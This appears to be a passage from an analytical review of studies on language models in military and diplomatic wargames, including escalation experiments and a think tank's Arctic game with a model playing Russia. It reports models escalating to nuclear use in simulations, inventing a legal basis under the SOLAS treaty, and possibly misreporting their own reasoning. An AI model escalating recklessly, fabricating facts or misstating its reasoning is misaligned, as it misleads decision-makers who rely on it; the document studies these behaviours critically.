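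In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion from the Center. They had eight invented nations, all run by the same model, interact over 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, even in a neutral scenario with no initial conflict, and none de-escalated significantly over the simulation. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26.

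But GPT-4 was among the least violent of the five. It never used nuclear weapons, and it took violent action only in the scenario that began with an invasion, in about 0.1% of its moves. Most of its escalation was posturing and non-violent pressure. The two studies are closer than their headlines suggest, because much of the advice that looked timid in Arlington, such as raising military readiness, would probably have counted as mild escalation under that scoring.

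### Newer models in a crisis

Later work by Elbaum and Panter (2025), *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, suggests that users can reduce escalation quite easily. They repeated part of the 14-day game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced it by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. That conclusion is too strong for a test of one small model, and they acknowledge that their scoring does not show whether the nations achieved their aims. This limitation matters because GPT-4 kept tensions down in the Center's game but still lost the islands.

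More recent models have looked far more dangerous in longer contests. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from minor ones to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most between games. In scenarios with no deadline, it was restrained and lost all four games as the other models learned to exploit this. When a deadline made defeat final, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. Still, a cautious result like GPT-4's in Arlington can't show how a model would behave under a deadline.

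Payne's games also offer evidence on both sides of the deterrence question. GPT-5.2's losses support the idea that an opponent will exploit visible restraint. But after 268 nuclear threats and other nuclear-level moves, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time and more often escalated in return. This weakens the case for firmness as a general rule, though it does not refute the Center's finding about naval escorts and sanctions, because Payne's opponents were models and the threats were nuclear.

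In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, again including GPT-5.2, to choose a course of action in 151 short scenarios. They varied the country being advised and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

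The repeated runs matter most for judging the Center's game. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single game therefore can't establish that GPT-4 is cautious. The broader pattern in the 2024 studies makes that claim about GPT-4 more plausible than the game alone does.

### Why the results differ

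One explanation is that developers train commercial models to avoid harmful replies, which seems to make them less violent. When Rivera and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 without that training, about 7% of its actions were nuclear. Payne suspects that such training raises the threshold for escalation without ruling it out. That would fit GPT-5.2's behavior under a deadline, but outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training to check.

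The text that models learn from may push them the other way. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and keep their doubts private. Such text could plausibly lead a model to make threats, but it can't by itself explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in two studies.

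Game design probably explains much of that contrast. A model answering a single question about a crisis has no opponent to beat, while in Payne's games it spends many turns facing a rival that keeps escalating, and one side has to win. League and Dawson (2026) saw a similar change within one game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Their AI players found ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. Once that side had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players went to nuclear war. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so the researchers cannot tell which design features made their results differ from Payne's.

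GPT-4's task in Arlington favored caution. The model was defending the status quo, two of its seven goals were explicitly about peace and containing the conflict, and it had no deadline. It also advised the United States, the country for which the newer models in the benchmark chose nuclear options least often. If it had been given China's role and told to take Taiwan within three turns, the same model might have looked much more aggressive.

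League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed model, changing only the goals and how the model chooses its moves. In the Taiwan game, the China players would also need to see both committees' decisions in the same written form, without knowing which came from GPT-4. Jaffer and Jones also suggested letting a model play the adversary, an idea the Center took up in its later Arctic game.

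## The Arctic wargame with a language model playing Russia

In November 2025 NSI had a language model play Russia against military officers from twelve NATO countries, in a fictional crisis near Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. The human experts who usually play the adversary are expensive and often unavailable, and they have their own biases, so NSI wanted to know whether a commercial model could do the job. The Center published the results in June 2026 as Keelin Coltrane Wolfe's *Playing the Adversary*. Wolfe, who heads NSI's wargaming program, found that the model kept up believable pressure and divided the allies, but was calmer and more orderly than Russia experts expect the Kremlin to be.

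### The crisis and the players

The game began with a Russian drilling platform anchored near Svalbard under escort from Russia's Northern Fleet. The platform was inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, where Norway controls fishing and drilling. The NATO players had to decide whether it was civilian infrastructure, ordinary business or a military encroachment. The organizers deliberately gave both sides incomplete information.

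The Blue Team consisted of fifteen defense attachés (officers posted to embassies) and senior military representatives from the United States, Canada and ten European countries, including Norway. Each turn, every country stated its priorities, and the group then had 30 minutes to agree on a joint response by majority. If the group failed to agree, NATO did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act. The real alliance needs all its members to agree, so Russia would find it easier to block a joint response than in the game.

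The Red Team ran on what Wolfe calls off-the-shelf "ChatGPT 4.0". No OpenAI model has exactly that name, so Wolfe could mean GPT-4, released in 2023, or GPT-4o, released in 2024. Both were already old, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025.

The model received the same scenario as the NATO players. Each turn, it wrote one Russian decision, which could include several actions. A gamemaster checked its output for obvious errors but did not rewrite it. The two sides made their opening moves simultaneously and then reacted to each other, with Russia moving last.

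Wolfe writes in the main text that the five turns cover about 24 hours in total, but in the appendix that each turn covers about 24 hours. The difference affects how realistic the moves look, because a government might manage a UN protest, an export ban and a staged video within a day but would struggle to do all three in about five hours.

### How the prompt weighed Russia's options

NSI's prompt described the Russian state as a group of institutions, each with a numerical weight. Putin's regime had the largest weight, and the other institutions included the defense and foreign ministries and two intelligence services, the FSB and the SVR. The model had to consider what these institutions wanted, Russia's strategic priorities and an escalation penalty, which was the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and domestic instability.

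Some weights could change during the game. For example, the defense ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO took military action, and the foreign ministry's rose by 0.1 if the diplomatic backlash grew. Wolfe thinks these adjustments were too small to change behavior meaningfully, but does not print the full prompt or the starting weights, so readers cannot check this directly.

All the numbers in the table are invented, and so is the simple formula, weighted support minus the penalty. Norway has just fired warning shots, and Russia can either block the Norwegian ships or fire on them.

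| Invented example | Weight | Block | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin's regime (support out of 10) | 0.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Defense ministry (support out of 10) | 0.3 | 6 | 9 |
| Foreign ministry (support out of 10) | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| Weighted support | | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Escalation penalty | | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Net score | | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Net score after adding 0.1 to the defense ministry's weight | | 5.5 | 2.0 |

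The defense ministry prefers to fire, so its extra weight helps that option more, but the gap only narrows from 3.8 to 3.5. Changing the decision would take thirteen such adjustments, and the game has only five turns. An adjustment of 0.1 changes the decision only when two options are nearly tied.

Averaging the risks can also hide a serious danger. The penalty of 5 for firing could be the average of 8 for NATO retaliation, 5 for Chinese disapproval and 2 for unrest at home. A real leader might treat a high risk of war with NATO as decisive, however low the other two risks were.

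It is also possible that the weights had little effect, because a language model does not necessarily carry out the calculation its prompt describes. NSI could test this by replaying one turn many times with very different weights and seeing whether the decisions changed.

### Norway tries to board the platform

At one point Norway tried to board the platform and inspect it. The model responded with five actions:

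- Armed Russian coast guard vessels blocked the approach.
- Russia made a formal protest to the UN Security Council.
- It immediately banned exports of Arctic crude oil.
- It staged media footage that presented the boarding as aggression.
- It started deniable undersea operations to deter another attempt.

This left Norway with no easy next step. Forcing a way past the coast guard would have supported Russia's story about Norwegian aggression, while waiting would have left the platform in place. According to Wolfe, the NATO players split over a Russian response that included a UN filing and staged footage, which appears to be this one. Some wanted to keep pushing, and others urged restraint because they feared losing the public argument.

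The oil ban makes less sense. The European Union had already banned seaborne imports of Russian crude in December 2022, so the ban in the game would probably have hurt Asian buyers, including China. The prompt treated China's disapproval as a drawback. Wolfe does not discuss this.

The model also sent unmanned vehicles to map weak points in undersea cables and placed entanglement devices near the platform, always in ways that Russia could deny. It presented its more visible military moves as protection for civilian research or safety at sea.

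### A calm and orderly Russia

The attachés and the outside experts recognized this mix of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations as Russian grey-zone action. Some participants said the speed of the model's replies kept them under pressure. Wolfe concludes that such a model could help planners find where allies disagree. This is the most promising use, because the model's moves only need to pose hard and plausible choices, even if they are not exactly what Moscow would do.

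The experts found the model's portrayal of Russia's temperament less convincing. The model never made a nuclear threat, never had Putin put personal pressure on another leader and never reacted out of proportion. One expert called it logical and measured, which the Kremlin often is not. Another compared Russia's approach to a repeated game of chicken, in which it expects the other side to back down first. The experts also thought that Russian leaders see hostility even in well-meant Western actions and often care more about avoiding humiliation than about material losses.

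The model's Russia was also too efficient. Its plans worked without supply problems, corruption or subordinates who hide bad news. Officers who practiced only against this opponent might be unprepared for a Russia that blunders or lashes out.

Some of the findings are hard to reconcile. Wolfe credits the model with pursuing long-term objectives, but later writes that it was unclear what outcome it sought. For example, it proposed a UN-hosted conference on the Arctic environment, which had no obvious connection to a Russian goal. Wolfe also praises the model for adapting to NATO's moves, while some participants thought it applied pressure whatever NATO did. Wolfe acknowledges that the reviewers sometimes had very different concerns, but gives no ratings or counts, so a criticism could have come from one reviewer or from most of them.

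### Factual errors and thin explanations

The model made at least two factual errors that the gamemaster's check did not stop. It offered Poland preferential terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform under the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out during the game that SOLAS does not provide for such zones.

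The SOLAS claim is probably the "fabricated legal framework" that Wolfe counts among the model's successes because it made the allies debate how to respond. A real Russian government might well make a false legal claim on purpose. But if the model got the treaty wrong by mistake, the realism was accidental, and the next mistake might be as useless as the gas offer.

The model's explanations were not detailed enough to settle the matter. The prompt asked for a rationale of two or three sentences and a one-line summary of each institution's view. The replies mostly described what a move would achieve and left out the alternatives. Participants complained that they could not interpret Russia's intent. NATO would not get an explanation from Moscow in a real crisis either, so the gamemaster and reviewers should receive a fuller account, while the players work out Russia's intent from its actions.

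### How far the evidence goes

The case for the model's realism rests on the opinions of the attachés and of four outside experts on Russia, who gave written feedback afterward. They are well qualified to spot an implausible move. But nobody knows what Russia would actually have done, and Wolfe accepts that this kind of behavior is inherently difficult to validate.

The biggest gap is that no human Red Team played the scenario, so the wargame can't test Wolfe's claim that the model performed well at forcing the kind of difficult choices a human team would produce. Officers from twelve countries might have disagreed just as much about moves that a retired diplomat wrote in an afternoon. NSI could have Russia experts play the same crisis and then show reviewers both sets of moves without saying which came from the model.

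As with Taiwan, NSI reports only one game. More runs would show how much the model's behavior varies, but they would not reveal a bias present in every run. League and Dawson compare this to weighing meat on a faulty scale, where repeating the measurement gives a precise but wrong answer. They recommend checking models against external evidence, such as human play or historical cases.

A NATO research group ran a similar scenario in June 2026, with simultaneous Russian hybrid actions in Svalbard and Estonia. Small Wars Journal's *One Game Can’t Answer the Arctic Question* (2026) describes how the Red Team tried to divide the alliance while staying below the threshold of Article 5, NATO's mutual defense clause. This resembles the model's strategy, but it is only modest support because the organizers had designed their games to study hybrid action short of war.

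### Faults of the prompt and faults of the model

Many of the weaknesses came from NSI's prompt. It left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which has a major role in cyber operations, disinformation and covert action. It gave Putin's regime the most weight but did not describe how Putin takes risks or what provokes him. It also penalized escalation and set no clear objective for Russia. A person who followed these instructions might also have played a calm, bureaucratic Russia.

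The model made the factual errors itself, although a stricter check would have caught them. Its steadiness could have come from the escalation penalty or from a tendency of language models to produce reasonable, consensus-style answers, and Wolfe blames both. GPT-4 had also been cautious in the Taiwan game, which had no such penalty, but there it was playing the United States.

Research on newer models gives the second explanation some support. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, with graduate students in four simulations, one of which was an Arctic crisis with Russia among the players. The models' choices matched the students' in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round decisions, depending on the model. Agreement was lowest in the Arctic game. The models' stated reasons were mostly about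 stability and cooperation, and seldom about power.

But that study prompted each model to act as a think-tank analyst who decides for every country, which may have encouraged such reasoning. Students are also a poor guide to how Moscow behaves. Newer models readily made nuclear threats in Payne's games, so calmness is not a fixed trait of language models.

### The proposed remedies

Wolfe proposes several changes for future games:

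- a profile of the leader's risk tolerance, personal triggers and style of signaling
- larger changes in behavior after specific events, such as more risk-taking after a humiliation or a retreat after a credible NATO commitment of force
- a fixed strategic objective that the gamemaster can see
- a record each turn of the alternatives the model considered and why it rejected them
- fact-checking before the players see a move
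- named officials, limited resources and friction between institutions

Fact-checking and adding the missing intelligence agency are easy improvements. The record of alternatives would also help reviewers check whether a move fits the stated objective. But League and Dawson warn that models can misreport their reasoning, so the record would be weaker evidence of what produced the move.

A fixed objective is riskier, since League and Dawson's AI players went to nuclear war only after one side had an explicit goal. NSI's simulated Russia could go from too cautious to too violent, so NSI should test different wordings of the goal before officers take part.

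If designers write in the leadership profile that humiliation makes Putin lash out, the model will probably have him lash out after a humiliation, and the game will illustrate the designers' theory without testing it. Such a game can still be useful for training, but it is little help in predicting what Putin would do. Running it with several rival profiles would at least show which conclusions depend on the theory.

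Models may not follow a profile reliably either. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, an article in the CIA's journal by Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), describes software that uses language models to play open-ended wargames. Its developers at In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that serves US intelligence agencies, have used public sources such as Wikipedia to build characters based on historical foreign leaders. They found that characters could significantly change the course of a game, but that a small model, Mistral 7B, often drifted toward diplomacy even when this contradicted its character. GPT-3.5 did so less, and larger models generally captured characters better. NSI therefore has a good reason to repeat its game with a newer model.

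### Other uses of AI in wargames

Most other projects have given AI a supporting role. In Snow Globe's April 2025 game with the CIA, six people worked on a fictional crisis with assistants running on GPT-4o. Players could choose among characters such as a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Tactician. Three-quarters of survey respondents said their assistant had suggested an option they had not considered, but probably only four people responded, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number.

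Brennan and colleagues regard a model's tendency to make things up as an advantage in wargames, because the model can fill in details about fictional countries. This advantage was limited in the Arctic game, because its countries were real and the attachés knew them well.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment on November 28, 2025, the same month as NSI's game. According to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), a game played entirely by AI had a coherent story but critical procedural failures. When people and AI played together, the AI was good at teaching the rules but worse at carrying them out accurately. Compliance improved significantly once the organizers put the rules into a structured format. The model in NSI's Arctic game was similarly fluent in strategy and weak on detail. A structured list of treaties and trade flows might have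 prevented its errors, but a leader's fear of humiliation is much harder to put into that kind of format.

The US Marine Corps is trying a different kind of AI adversary. Harper (2026) reported in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that a competition scheduled to run from December 2026 to April 2027 will pit people against a system that uses computational game theory. A language model will only help players review their performance afterward. The game-theory system may be a strong opponent in a battle between drone swarms and carrier groups, but because it is built to find the best move, it is unlikely to reproduce the pride and misjudgment that the Russia experts found lacking in NSI's game.

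In *Dangers and Benefits of Generative AI use in Wargaming*, slides for a 2025 wargaming conference, Ruby Booth (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories advises against letting a language model play the adversary, or Red, because nobody can properly review its moves and it may play a predictable, "average" Red. Booth adds that needing human Red players pushes organizations to train people who understand the adversary. NSI's game supports the concern about predictability, although its prompt was partly responsible for the model's predictable play.

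Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for that purpose. NSI has not published enough about its prompt for outsiders to assess whether its wargame is safe to use that way. Matlin does support using wargames to test the models themselves, which is closer to what NSI set out to do.

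Panda and Reddie prefer to have people play the adversary, with a model to help them think through likely responses. A Russia expert could then use the model's speed and range of ideas, add the threats and bluster it left out, and discard the gas offer to Poland before the other players saw it.
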